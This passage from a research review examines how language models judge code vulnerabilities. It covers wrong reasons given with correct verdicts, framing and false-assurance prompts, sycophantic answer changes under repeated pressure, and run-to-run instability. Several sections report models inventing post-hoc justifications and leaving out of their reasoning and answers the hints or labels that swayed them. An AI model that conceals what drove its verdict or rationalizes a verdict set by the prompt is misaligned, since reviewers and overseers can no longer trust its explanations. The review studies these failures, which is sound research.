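The shares above pool all ten models. For Grok-4, a reasoning model, 39 of 128 correct verdicts under the neutral prompt (30.5%) had wrong reasons, close to the pooled 34.6%. Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had F1 scores of about 60 to 65 for the verdict alone, while always answering "vulnerable" would score 67 on balanced pairs. Their scores fell to between 29 and 50 when the explanation also had to be right. The gap was widest for Llama 3.1 8B, which flagged over 80% of the vulnerable code under the neutral prompt but gave the right cause for less than 10%.

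On the much simpler Juliet programs, the reasoning models explained the flaws far better than the standard ones. On the real CVEs, even Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 explained both versions of a pair correctly less than 30% of the time. That figure is a share of all pairs, including those in which the model never found the flaw, so it does not establish Lu and colleagues' conclusion that a model which identifies a vulnerability misunderstands the patch more than 70% of the time.

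Group averages mix the effect of reasoning with every other difference between the models. A smaller test in the same paper comes closer to isolating that effect. Lu and colleagues ran two 8-billion-parameter models in an ordinary and a reasoning form on 114 functions from SVEN, another public collection of vulnerable and repaired code, and also tried asking for step-by-step reasoning. The following counts are calculated from their percentages for the prompt that did not name the flaw type.

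| Model and mode | Right cause named (of 57 vulnerable) | False alarms (of 57 patched) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, plain question | 31 | 27 |
| Qwen3 8B, step-by-step request | 44 | 33 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning form | 34 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 8B, plain question | 24 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 8B, step-by-step request | 19 (of 56) | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 8B, reasoning form | 26 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, plain question | 40 | 18 |
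| Claude Sonnet 4.5, step-by-step request | 41 | 18 |

Only Qwen's reasoning version improved on both counts. Nemotron's reasoning version showed no improvement. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made Qwen flag more code and Nemotron less, and did not change how much Claude flagged. With 57 functions in each column, Qwen's gain is suggestive at best. Still, the gain was in its explanations as well as its readiness to flag code, which was not the case when DeepSeek's flash model was compared with reasoning on and off.

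### The mistakes that look like rationalization

Lu and colleagues sorted the faulty explanations into 12 kinds, which they defined by hand, and then had GPT-5 label all 2,846 cases. On a sample, GPT-5's labels agreed substantially with the human ones (a kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Several kinds read as if the model were defending a verdict it had already reached. In the "fallacy of incomplete evidence", the model cites whatever supports its conclusion and leaves out the check that would refute it. In "spurious causality", it blames a superficial feature of the code, and in "over-inference", it builds an elaborate attack scenario from a weak clue.

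Incomplete evidence was among the most common problems, with 109 cases in DeepSeek-V3's 456 answers. The models invented code elements less often, with 21 cases in Grok-4's answers. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly stay faithful to the code and have more trouble keeping a long argument consistent.

A model would leave out the inconvenient check if it were defending a verdict, but also if it had overlooked the check. The label describes only the text, so it can't distinguish these causes. Lu and colleagues also noticed that errors came in chains, in which misreading a branch early on led to an unsupported claim about the cause later. If the models worked in the order in which they wrote, those errors ran from reading to verdict, whereas rationalization starts with the verdict. However, the order of the text doesn't prove that the models worked in that order.

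Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, had two security experts read newer models' explanations for 64 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions from SVEN. The flaw in each pair was a use-after-free, meaning that the program uses memory after releasing it. GPT-5.5 judged 60% of the functions correctly and flagged 49% of the patched ones, so it must have flagged about 69% of the vulnerable ones, but it named a use-after-free in only 16%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each named it in 13%, and Gemma 4, a smaller open model, in 3%.

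Between 19% and 34% of the answers relied on claims about code that the model had not seen. For example, Sonnet 5 judged one Linux function safe by claiming that, by kernel convention, the caller always passes a valid pointer, although nobody had told it so. The abstract's statement that about 60% of correct verdicts come with fabricated or unverifiable claims goes further than this audit supports. The closest result is that Sonnet 5 referred to outside knowledge, such as known CVEs, in 44% of its answers, and 61% of those references were wrong.

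In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues had six models write their analyses as structured records of the variables, the operations on them and the state of each piece of memory, so that a program could check most of each record against the code. Sonnet 5 once recorded that a pointer was set to null and used in the next step, but still reported that the function had no null-pointer error. Across the six models, 64% of the records with correct verdicts and 59% of those with incorrect ones failed a check of whether the verdict followed from the recorded steps.

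If those rates are right, the verdict often does not depend on the written reasoning. But the rates are hard to measure reliably. When Hu and colleagues asked three other language models to list the errors in 3,000 such records, GPT-4.1 reported this kind of contradiction 152 times and a DeepSeek model reported it 2,205 times.

They draw two further conclusions that the data support less well. The first is that models are often right for the wrong reasons, because flaws were as common in explanations of correct verdicts as of incorrect ones. But the hand-checked models were right only 46% to 60% of the time, and when correctness is mostly chance, it cannot correlate with the quality of the explanations. The second is that models commit to "vulnerable" early and then invent a supporting trace, because in 32% of pairs both versions produced exactly the same errors. But the two versions of a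 function share most of their text, so a model that misreads a shared line will make the same error on both.

### Wrong reasons for flags that framing produced or spared

Two of the studies that varied the framing also checked explanations. In one, Alexopoulos and colleagues asked six models about the files in their 250 CrossVul pairs, under a neutral prompt and under reassuring ones. Two researchers then compared each justification for flagging a vulnerable file with the actual patch. Under the neutral prompt, 46.0% of Claude Opus 4.5's justifications were wrong, as were 71.0% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's. Opus was the only one of the six models that got fewer than half of its justifications wrong.

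The strongest reassurance was a statement that the file did not contain the type of flaw it in fact contained. It lowered Opus's detection rate from 95.7% to 88.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 97.4% to 75.5%. But the share of flags with correct justifications rose from 54.0% to 61.5% for Opus and from 42.4% to 58.5% for Sonnet. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of vulnerable files in which the model both raised a flag and named the real flaw, which rose from about 52% to 55% for Opus and from about 41% to 44% for Sonnet.

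On balance, the false assurance led these two models to drop only flags that had the wrong reason to begin with. A model that was just justifying the prompt's claim would have dropped its real findings as readily as the spurious ones. This is the best evidence against rationalization in either framing study, but it is flawed because denying that a file contains SQL injection also directs the model's attention to SQL injection, which may have helped it find the real bug.

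The false assurance hurt GPT-4o-mini's performance far more. This older, cheaper model flagged 240 vulnerable files under the neutral prompt but only nine under the false assurance, eight of them for the right reason. Even if its justifications under the neutral prompt were wrong 71% of the time, the worst rate in the study, about 70 would have been correct, and nearly all of those flags disappeared.

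Shahriar and colleagues examined nine vulnerable functions that GPT 5.2 had cleared under the neutral prompt and when the prompt named the junior developer, but flagged when the prompt named the former Project Zero engineer. The model identified the actual vulnerability in two of the nine, was partly right in two more, and was clearly wrong in the other five.

One of the five involves a reachable assertion (CWE-617), a check that an attacker can make fail in order to crash the program. The following C++ is a simplified, invented example with the features Shahriar and colleagues describe.

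```cpp
void index_attributes(const OpDef& op) {
    for (const auto& attr : op.attrs()) {
        DCHECK(table.count(attr.name()) == 0);
        table[attr.name()] = &attr;
    }
}
```

The `DCHECK` line stops the program if two attributes have the same name. Nothing earlier in the code rejects duplicate names, so someone can crash the process by supplying a model file that contains them. The next line stores a pointer to each attribute. The pointer remains valid as long as `op` exists, because the `&` in `const auto& attr` makes `attr` another name for the stored element. If the loop copied each element instead, the code would store a dangling pointer, because each copy is destroyed at the end of its iteration.

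Under the neutral prompt, GPT 5.2's explanation was that the function uses pointers to stable elements. When the prompt credited the engineer, the explanation became "Stores pointers to loop variable; potential dangling pointer." The explanations contradict each other about the same line, and each is consistent with the verdict it accompanied. Neither mentions the assertion.

Shahriar and colleagues call this inventing a post-hoc justification for a verdict determined by the context, and the example matches what the hypothesis predicts. However, there are only nine cases. The model identified the code's behavior correctly in two of them, with a 95% interval of 3% to 60%. Its explanations were wrong in five of the nine (56%), which is within the range that Alexopoulos and colleagues found for other models under neutral wording. The flips also came from single runs, and a model that is unsure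 whether the loop copies its elements might describe the line differently on two runs of the same prompt.

Shahriar and colleagues list the answer format's fields as verdict, location and explanation. If GPT 5.2 filled them in that order without reasoning beforehand, it wrote every explanation, including the correct ones, after giving its verdict.

### Justification, guess or another bug

A model can correctly call code vulnerable but give the wrong reason in at least three ways. It may be justifying a verdict it took from the prompt. It may flag most code by default and happen to be right, in which case the explanation is filler. Or it may have found a real bug other than the one in the CVE record. These possibilities lead to different predictions.

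| Account | Is the named flaw real? | Verdict on the patched version | When only the prompt changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justifying the prompt's verdict | Usually not | Follows the same prompt | Verdict and explanation change to suit it |
| Guessing from a habit of flagging | Usually not | "Vulnerable" about as often | Little change beyond noise |
| Another real bug | Yes | "Vulnerable", since the bug is still there | Little change beyond noise |

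The existing data can partly identify the third case. Alexopoulos and colleagues checked a sample of 40 of Opus's flags on patched files and found that 57.5% were genuine bugs, including an unbounded read in a program from the OpenJPEG image library that its developers later fixed. Since most patches change only a few lines, a similar share of Opus's "wrong" justifications on vulnerable files is probably real too. In that case, only about a fifth of its correct flags came with an invented flaw, rather than 46%. This estimate is rough, since the interval around 57.5% runs from about 41% to 73%. The correction would be smaller for the weaker models, whose flags on patched files were genuine far less often.

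Lu and colleagues compared each explanation for vulnerable code with a single reference. Hu and colleagues did the same in their hand audit when they checked whether the model had named a use-after-free. Neither comparison can distinguish an invented flaw from a real one missing from the reference. Both studies' prompts contained less code than a 700-line file, which leaves less room for unrelated bugs, but Lu and colleagues' prompts also included callers and definitions from elsewhere in the project.

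The first two accounts are much harder to tell apart. A neutral prompt contains no verdict for the model to defend, so wrong reasons given in response look like guesses. But a request for a security review may itself suggest that something is wrong. In that case, the model's habit of flagging code determines the verdict and the model still composes its explanation afterwards to fit, so the two accounts merge.

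The faulty explanations don't help to distinguish the two accounts. Alexopoulos and colleagues judged 181 flags on patched files to be false alarms. In 40% of these, the model had missed a check or a sanitizing step in the file, and in 39% it had misstated what the code does. Opus, for instance, reported an overflow in `(MagickSizeType) width*height` because it assumed that the program multiplies before converting to a 64-bit number. In C the conversion comes first. Either account would explain such a mistake, and so would careless reading with no prior verdict.

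To tell whether explanations follow the code or the prompt, a researcher would need the same model's explanations under neutral and leading prompts, each repeated several times. If the prompt determines the verdict, the explanations should differ more between prompts than between runs of one prompt. Shahriar and colleagues used both kinds of prompt and repeated the runs on a smaller subset, but they examined the explanations for only a handful of flipped verdicts.

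### Varying how long a model reasons

None of these studies varied only the length of the reasoning. Lu and colleagues used a different model for each condition in their main audit, and in the SVEN test they compared two forms of a model rather than several reasoning lengths. Alexopoulos and colleagues used one setting per model, and Shahriar and colleagues capped the length of the explanations to keep the models comparable.

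The amount of checking required is probably part of the reason. The neutral prompt alone gave Alexopoulos and colleagues about 1,360 justifications to check, and testing four levels of reasoning effort would have quadrupled that. Using a language model instead of human readers is risky without a reference answer. Such a judge rated records error-free in 87% of the cases where Hu and colleagues' mechanical checks had found an error.

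No 2026 study appears to have examined models' reasoning under leading security prompts at more than one reasoning length. Hu and colleagues come closest in how they analyze explanations, but their prompts contain no claims. A suitable experiment could combine parts of the existing ones. It would use pairs of vulnerable and patched code in which the cause of the vulnerability is known, and attach to each version a true claim, a false claim or no claim about one specific check, as Liu and Gao did. It would then test one model without reasoning and with three fixed limits on reasoning length, running every condition several times.

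The experimenter has to set the limits on reasoning length. If the model chooses how long to reason, it will reason longest about the hardest functions, and that alone will make long reasoning look harmful. The outcomes to record are discrimination, the share of flags that name the real flaw, and the share of false claims that the model rejects. As the limit rises, the difference between the model's responses to true and false claims should grow only if the model checks them.

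Two tests would show whether the verdict depends on the reasoning. The first is to interrupt the model a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through its reasoning and ask for its verdict. If the interrupted verdict under a false assurance nearly always equals the final one, the model had settled on its verdict early. The second is to take the reasoning that a model wrote under a neutral prompt and insert it after a leading one. The written reasoning matters if the verdict follows it rather than the prompt. Both tests need a model whose reasoning the experimenter can edit, which in practice means one with published weights.

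The sample must also be larger than in most of the studies so far. Suppose a false assurance makes a model stop flagging 15% of the vulnerable functions in a sample, while noise makes it start flagging another 5%. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.04 for that difference with 100 functions and about 0.002 with 200. Showing that the loss shrinks as the reasoning gets longer requires comparing two such differences, so it would take several hundred pairs.

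## Framing tests of reasoning models outside code

Code-security studies rarely compare different sizes of the same model, and most examine only the short explanation given with a verdict, not the reasoning before it. Researchers have compared model sizes and examined reasoning on other tasks, including spotting toxic comments and answering exam questions. Their results are indirect evidence about code, but they help separate the effects of size and reasoning from those of other differences between models.

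### One question in positive and negated form

In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models as judges of text. They asked two opposite questions about each item, such as whether a comment is toxic and whether it is non-toxic. A consistent judge answers yes to one and no to the other. The models judged 1,000 comments for toxicity, 1,000 answers for truthfulness, 1,000 sentences for grammar, and 300 replies for usable help with a harmful goal (jailbreak detection).

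The equivalent for code would be to ask "is this vulnerable?" and "is this secure?" about the same function. A model that gives the same answer to both is responding to the wording, either by agreeing with it or by rejecting it. The inconsistency rate is the share of items where the two answers match, so random answers score 50% and a model that always says no scores 100%. A low rate does not show that a model can find flaws, because a model that calls every function vulnerable and none secure has a rate of 0% and a d′ of 0. A test on code would therefore need to ask both questions about both versions of each vulnerable–patched pair.

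| Judge | Inconsistency, average of four tasks (%) | Jailbreak detection only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 47.7 | 53.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 59.5 | 63.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 16.7 | 32.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 26.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 8.2 | 10.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 7.0 | 11.0 |
| LLaMA 3.3, 70B | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 7.6 | 10.2 |
| o4-mini | 7.6 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 | 5.8 | 10.7 |

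Larger Qwen models were clearly more consistent. The 14-billion-parameter model breaks the trend only because it contradicted itself on 71% of the toxicity items. Without that task, inconsistency falls with each increase in size, from 64% at 3 billion parameters to 8% at 72 billion. Most of the drop occurs among the smaller models, and going from 32 to 72 billion makes little difference. The LLaMA models show the same pattern, with inconsistency falling from 66% at 1 billion parameters to 8% at 70 billion.

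The evidence on reasoning is weaker. The reasoning model o4-mini was no more consistent than GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model from the same company. GPT-5 contradicted itself on about 155 of the 3,300 items, against about 230 for GPT-4o, but it is also a newer model. On jailbreak detection, the task closest to a security review, GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o, and LLaMA 3.3, which is not a reasoning model, had the lowest contradiction rate of the 14 models. Every model was also prompted to think step by step and give a one-sentence rationale before answering, so all of them did some reasoning.

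Chance explains little of the disagreement between the two wordings. When Hwang and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini three times on identical prompts, its answers disagreed 0.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% when the wording changed.

They also print two cases in which GPT-5 contradicted itself. In the first, it said yes when asked whether a reply gave concrete guidance for a video game glorifying violence against civilians, because the reply listed specific design elements. It also said yes when asked whether the reply avoided such guidance, because the description was generic. In the second, it answered no to both questions about a plan to steal from a charity, calling the reply too vague the first time and specific enough to help a thief the second time. Both cases look like post-hoc justification, but the rationales support agreeing with either wording in the first case and disagreeing with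 either wording in the second. Two selected examples aren't enough to tell how common either pattern is.

Negation is only one way to build an answer into a question. *FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) also adds premises that are true but selective. One asks whether a legal query is a consumer matter "given the user's dissatisfaction with a store that closed permanently", when the query is about which office to sue. The code equivalent would be a prompt that correctly mentions one length check and then asks whether the function is safe. *FramingQA* reports good average accuracy but near-zero robustness across nine open models of 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. A case counts as robust only if the model answers every variant correctly. The yes-or-no cases have about 60 variants each, so a model that is right 95% of the time, with its errors spread at random, would pass only about 5%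 of these cases. The near-zero figure is therefore compatible with fairly mild sensitivity to framing.

### Longer reasoning on judgement calls

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) varied the length of the reasoning. It used 30 short management scenarios, five for each of six biases known from human psychology, including the framing effect and anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number). Each scenario has a control version and a manipulated version, and the model picks an option on a numbered scale. The score is how far its choice moves between the two versions, as a share of the scale.

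Reasoning did not reduce that distance. GPT-5.1 moved by an average of 0.24 with reasoning off and 0.30 with it on. Across four model families, the reasoning models moved 0.03 further than their non-reasoning counterparts, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to +0.07. The difference is not significant, but the interval nearly rules out a useful reduction, at least on these 30 scenarios. On the five framing scenarios, every model moved by about a third of the scale on average, in the opposite direction from people. A researcher who looked only for the human pattern would have wrongly concluded that framing did not affect the models.

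A ceiling on reasoning tokens was a poor way to control how much a model reasons. Kraishan set ceilings of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens and counted what each model used. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 437, 575 and 620 tokens. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every setting, because the service that relayed the requests converts the ceiling into an effort level. The ceilings did not limit DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3, and 79% of R1's calls exceeded the lowest one. Anyone who repeats the experiment on code should record the tokens each model uses, because different ceilings may produce the same amount of reasoning.

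The finding therefore covers only answers of up to about 3,400 tokens. The scenarios also contain no fact that would settle the choice, so a model that reasons for longer has nothing more to find. Kraishan cites earlier work by Knipper and colleagues in which the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 resisted framing, but not the other biases, better than other models did.

### Suggested answers and repeated pressure

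Reasoning usually helps on exam questions, which have a right answer that reasoning can reach. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 3,096 such questions, adding a suggestion that was always wrong. The table shows how often each model adopted the suggestion when the prompt credited it to a Stanford professor, with separate figures for questions the model had answered correctly and incorrectly without the suggestion.

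| Model | Originally right: direct answer → step by step (%) | Originally wrong: direct answer → step by step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 84 → 21 | 91 → 41 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77 → 44 | 84 → 36 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 51 → 18 | 64 → 22 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 50 → 23 | 56 → 31 |
| o3-mini | 22 → 12 | 35 → 27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16 → 25 | 37 → 57 |

Five models followed the professor less often when they worked step by step. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the professor more often, and the same happened when the suggestion came from the user. The figures don't show why, but this exception means step-by-step reasoning can't be treated as a dependable safeguard. Most of these models are also old, and only o3-mini was trained in long reasoning.

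Feng and colleagues then looked inside the three open models to estimate which answer each one favoured at each point in its text. The models already leaned towards the suggestion before writing their first word, but the lean changed as they reasoned. This counts against the idea that the answer is fixed in advance and the reasoning has no effect on it. When reasoning moved a model towards the suggestion, its text often contained contradictions, arithmetic errors or invented facts. Models that moved away from the suggestion rarely mentioned the correction in their text.

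*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tests whether models change their answers under pressure. Nine reasoning models and one standard model, GPT-4o, were each asked 700 multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model answered correctly, the researchers sent it eight challenges in random order, such as "Are you sure?", an insult, or a suggested wrong answer. Dividing the paper's counts of changed answers by the number of correct first answers gives the share of those answers that each model abandoned at least once.

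| Model | Gave up a correct answer at least once (%) | Average accuracy under pressure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 98.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.7 | 98.9 |
| Grok-3 | 6.5 | 97.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.2 | 96.3 |
| Grok-4.1 | 14.2 | 97.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.1 | 96.5 |
| Qwen-3 | 20.3 | 95.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40.4 | 89.9 |
| Claude 4.5 | 52.3 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4o (standard) | not reported | 91.3 |

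Seven of the nine reasoning models were more accurate under pressure than GPT-4o. On a score that penalises early mistakes more heavily, all but Claude 4.5 were significantly better. The reasoning models differ from each other far more than they differ as a group from GPT-4o, so reasoning cannot be the main factor in how steady a model is. Newer models are not reliably better either, since GPT-5.2 gave in to pressure more than twice as often as GPT-5.1.

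The experiment challenged only correct answers, so GPT-4o had 547 answers challenged and Claude 4.5 had 664, probably including harder questions that GPT-4o had missed. This makes Claude look somewhat worse than it is, although Grok-4.1 had nearly as many answers challenged and held firm. A model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score, so the experiment can't separate firmness from good judgement without a matching set of wrong answers that the model ought to abandon.

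Li and colleagues sort the failures into five kinds and conclude that self-doubt and social conformity account for half of them. That ranking largely reflects how many of the eight messages fall into each category. Social conformity covers three, self-doubt two, emotional pressure two, and suggestion of a wrong answer one. Failures per message are fairly even, at 112 for conformity, 169 for self-doubt, 139 for emotional pressure and 155 for suggestion. In every model, the count for the fifth kind, "reasoning fatigue", is exactly the same as the count of answers that switched back and forth, so the label renames that pattern without explaining it.

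Most of the lapses were temporary. In 173 of Claude's 347 lapses, it returned to the right answer after two or more wrong rounds. If a code reviewer wavers in this way, its final verdict depends on when the conversation stops.

### Whether the reasoning admits the hint

A model can follow a cue without mentioning it. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, added hints to exam questions and, when a model changed its answer to match the hint, read its reasoning. According to the summary in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. Earlier that year, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* reported that reasoning models mentioned such cues more often than standard models, which rarely did.

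*Lie to Me* repeats the Anthropic experiment on 12 open reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The models changed to the hinted answer in 20% to 45% of cases, depending on the model, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of those changes overall. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged it in 75%, nearly double its earlier rate, probably in part because the new hints were more explicit. Neither model size nor length of reasoning predicted how often a model acknowledged hints. The number of parameters a model uses per word explained 7% of the variation, and the model with the longest reasoning ranked tenth of 12.

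A model that acknowledges hints more often in its reasoning trace can also be more likely to follow them. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3.1 acknowledged hints 81% of the time and followed them 34% of the time, compared with 57% and 26% for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3. The newer Qwen3.5-27B also acknowledged and followed hints more often than the older QwQ-32B.

A keyword search found the hint in about 87% of the reasoning traces but only 29% of the final answers shown to the user. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers. The code studies that examined only the explanation beside a verdict may therefore have missed acknowledgements that appeared in the reasoning.

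Measuring whether a model acknowledges a hint is difficult. For hints credited to a professor, one automatic method found an acknowledgement in 97% of cases and another in 54%. The stricter method counts a trace only if its reasoning depends on the hint, so it would exclude one that mentions the professor and then builds its own argument for the same answer. A rationalization would also look like this, and a researcher who counts mentions would score it as honest.

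Models used as judges seem no more likely to mention such cues. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), labelling one answer as an expert's and the other's source as unknown shifted the judges' choices by 18 points, but the judges almost never mentioned the label in their rationales. *Context Over Content* kept the graded text constant over 18,240 judgements and found that judges were more lenient when the prompt warned that low scores had consequences for the model being graded. The sentence about delays had a similar effect on vulnerability verdicts in the experiment by Shahriar and colleagues.

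### From these tasks to code

LLaMA 3.3 appears in both kinds of study, so it offers a check on whether these results transfer to code. As a judge, it contradicted itself on 8% of items, but in the experiment by Shahriar and colleagues the task wording changed about 30% or more of its verdicts on vulnerable C and C++ functions. Although the questions in the two studies differ, a gap that large suggests that a model's consistency on easier judgements is a poor guide to its consistency on code. Most judges can tell a toxic comment from a harmless one, while LLaMA 3.3 could barely tell vulnerable functions from patched ones.

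Similarly, the models in the study by Feng and colleagues were more likely to follow the professor on exam questions they had originally got wrong. This held for all six models when they answered directly and for five of the six when they reasoned step by step. A model that judges vulnerable–patched pairs correctly only slightly more often than chance has few well-grounded verdicts that reasoning could protect from framing.

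Code has an advantage over a management scenario because a reader can test many claims against the text. Superficial features can still sway models, however. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, by Moon, Hwang and colleagues, found that models grading whether code is correct changed their judgements with variable names, comments and formatting. The bigger obstacle is that an isolated function leaves out the surrounding code. The single check in the table-reading function `read_item` is enough to refute a claim that the code rejects negative indexes, but the function alone cannot show whether every caller has already rejected them. A reasoning model should have an advantage on claims that the text can refute, provided it compares them with the text, which Liu and Gao's models often failed to do for false assurances. On claims about callers, it is in much the same position as the models in Kraishan's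 scenarios, unless it can open the calling code or answer that it cannot tell.

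## Repeated runs and agents that test their own findings

An agent with access to a whole repository can read the code that calls a function, which a model shown only that function cannot see. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes such agents as language models with tools for reading files, following data through a program and running code, which they use to test and revise their own hypotheses. Audits of real projects are closer to how developers now use models than single verdicts are. They are weak evidence about framing because the auditors rarely deliberately change only the prompt, but they are better evidence about how much results vary when the prompt stays the same.

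### One known bug in a hundred runs

The best-known example comes from the security researcher Sean Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*. He gave OpenAI's reasoning model o3 code from ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over the SMB network protocol. He had already found a bug there by hand, CVE-2025-37778, in which the kernel frees a record of the logged-in user during authentication and can then keep using it. He sent o3, which had no tools, about 3,300 lines of code, enough to contain the whole path from network packet to bug, and repeated the same request 100 times.

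Eight runs found the bug, 66 reported no bug, and there were 28 false reports. These add up to 102, possibly because a run can contain more than one report. When Heelan supplied about 12,000 lines, covering all the command handlers, only one run in 100 found the bug. But another of those runs reported a similar flaw in the logoff code, which Heelan had not known about and which became CVE-2025-37899.

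At a detection rate of 8%, it takes 28 runs to have a 90% chance of finding the bug at least once, and at 1% it takes 230. An experiment would need about 550 runs under each prompt to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that a reassuring sentence had halved the rate from 8% to 4%. Heelan describes o3 as a two- to threefold improvement over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which found the bug in 3 of 100 runs, but a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in five.

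Heelan also used framing in his prompt, telling the model to look for use-after-free bugs and to prefer reporting nothing over raising a false alarm. He says he had no idea whether this helped and compares it to saying a prayer. Mentioning the consequences of false alarms lowered recall in the experiment by Shahriar and colleagues, so Heelan's instruction to avoid them may account for some of the 66 runs that reported nothing. Another 100 runs without that instruction would have tested this.

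The explanations also varied between runs. Heelan first proposed clearing the pointer after freeing the record, but later realised that this was not enough, because two connections can share a session and one can use the pointer just before the other clears it. Some of o3's reports contained the same mistake, while others noted that the repair would fail.

### Repeated scans of whole projects

Later studies found similar instability in newer models. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, scanned one version of the Python imaging library Pillow ten times with gpt-5-mini. Their system finds code that matches rules drawn from past CVE repairs, then has an agent judge each match. Every run judged the same 8,115 matches and reported between 125 and 147 findings, but the findings differed from run to run. Of the 243 different findings reported across the ten runs,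 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one.

The findings varied more between runs than the agreement rate suggests. Of the candidates, 93% received the same verdict all ten times, mostly because they were easy to dismiss. On average, a second run found 32 issues that the first had missed, and since the totals were similar, it must have dropped about as many.

The agent judged related candidates in batches, and verdicts within a batch also tended to flip together, with a correlation of 0.71. Tests such as McNemar's treat each changed verdict as independent, so they would overstate the evidence for a framing effect in this kind of scan.

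Wu and colleagues ran six other models once each on the same candidates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 8 findings, Gemini 3.1 Pro 36, GPT-5.6 Sol 121 and GPT-5.5 127. A single gpt-5-mini run included 78% of the findings of GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, almost the same as the 79% overlap between two gpt-5-mini runs. Switching to a larger model therefore changed the list of findings about as much as rerunning the small one. The larger models ran only once, so the study doesn't show whether their findings vary less between runs.

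Tests on Claude models give little sign that more reasoning effort or a newer release helps. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five identical scans of ten small JavaScript applications with each model and setting. Their employer, Snyk, sells the static analyser whose findings they used as the reference. Of the 158 findings that matched the reference, 134 appeared in all five scans, while 80 of the 161 that did not match appeared only once.

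Opus 4.6 was the steadiest model, repeating all 25 of its matched findings at medium effort and 25 of 26 at high effort. Sonnet 4.6 repeated 29 of 36 at both settings. The newer Opus 4.7 repeated 74% at its maximum setting. It also reported 36 extra findings, compared with 5 or 6 for Opus 4.6, so it may have been less steady because it reported more borderline cases.

Consistent results can also be wrong. In one application, all 25 model runs reported SQL injection in a function that only prints the query text and returns an empty list, so repeating the runs would not expose the error.

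Among studies of the newest models, *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) has the broadest selection. It tested 24 pairings of a model with agent software, some using models released since July 2026, such as Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Each pairing scanned a production codebase twice. The codebase's flaws were not public at the time, so the models could not have memorised them. The share of a pairing's distinct findings that appeared in both scans ranged from 0.35 to 0.83. A few pairings ran with different settings the second time, which may explain some of the lower values. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) also found that no model gave consistent results across three identical runs, although Gemini came close.

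### A short prompt and a detailed one

Galea Curmi and Wilde also deliberately varied the prompt, which is rare in audits of real code. The short prompt asked the model to review the source code for vulnerabilities. The detailed one described the model as an expert who thinks like an attacker, listed about 27 types of flaw and explained how to check for existing protections. The table gives the average number of confirmed security findings per scan and the share of reports rejected or left unconfirmed after later review.

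| Model | Findings, short → detailed prompt | Change | False or unconfirmed reports (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 → 86.5 | +8% | 10.0 → 6.5 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 → 91.5 | +26% | 18.4 → 11.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 → 71.5 | +134% | 13.3 → 28.4 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 13.0 → 21.0 | +62% | 32.3 → 20.8 |

The strongest model, GPT-5.5, depended least on the wording. But it already found a lot with the short prompt, so useful advice could add less. The number of findings under the short prompt could shift by a third between runs, so the 8% gain can't be distinguished from noise. GLM-5.1's share of false or unconfirmed reports more than doubled along with its findings, so part of its gain came from flagging more code.

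This tests the effect of helpful guidance, and neither prompt made a false claim about the code. A false assurance may still sway a model that needs less help from the prompt.

### Projects rewritten the way developers rewrite them

Besides wording, changes to the code can make results unstable, both in single functions, as described earlier, and in whole projects. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent could find a vulnerability in one version of a project and miss it in the next, although the flaw was still there. In the Mongoose networking library, the agent stopped finding a flaw after a developer moved two function calls into separate files.

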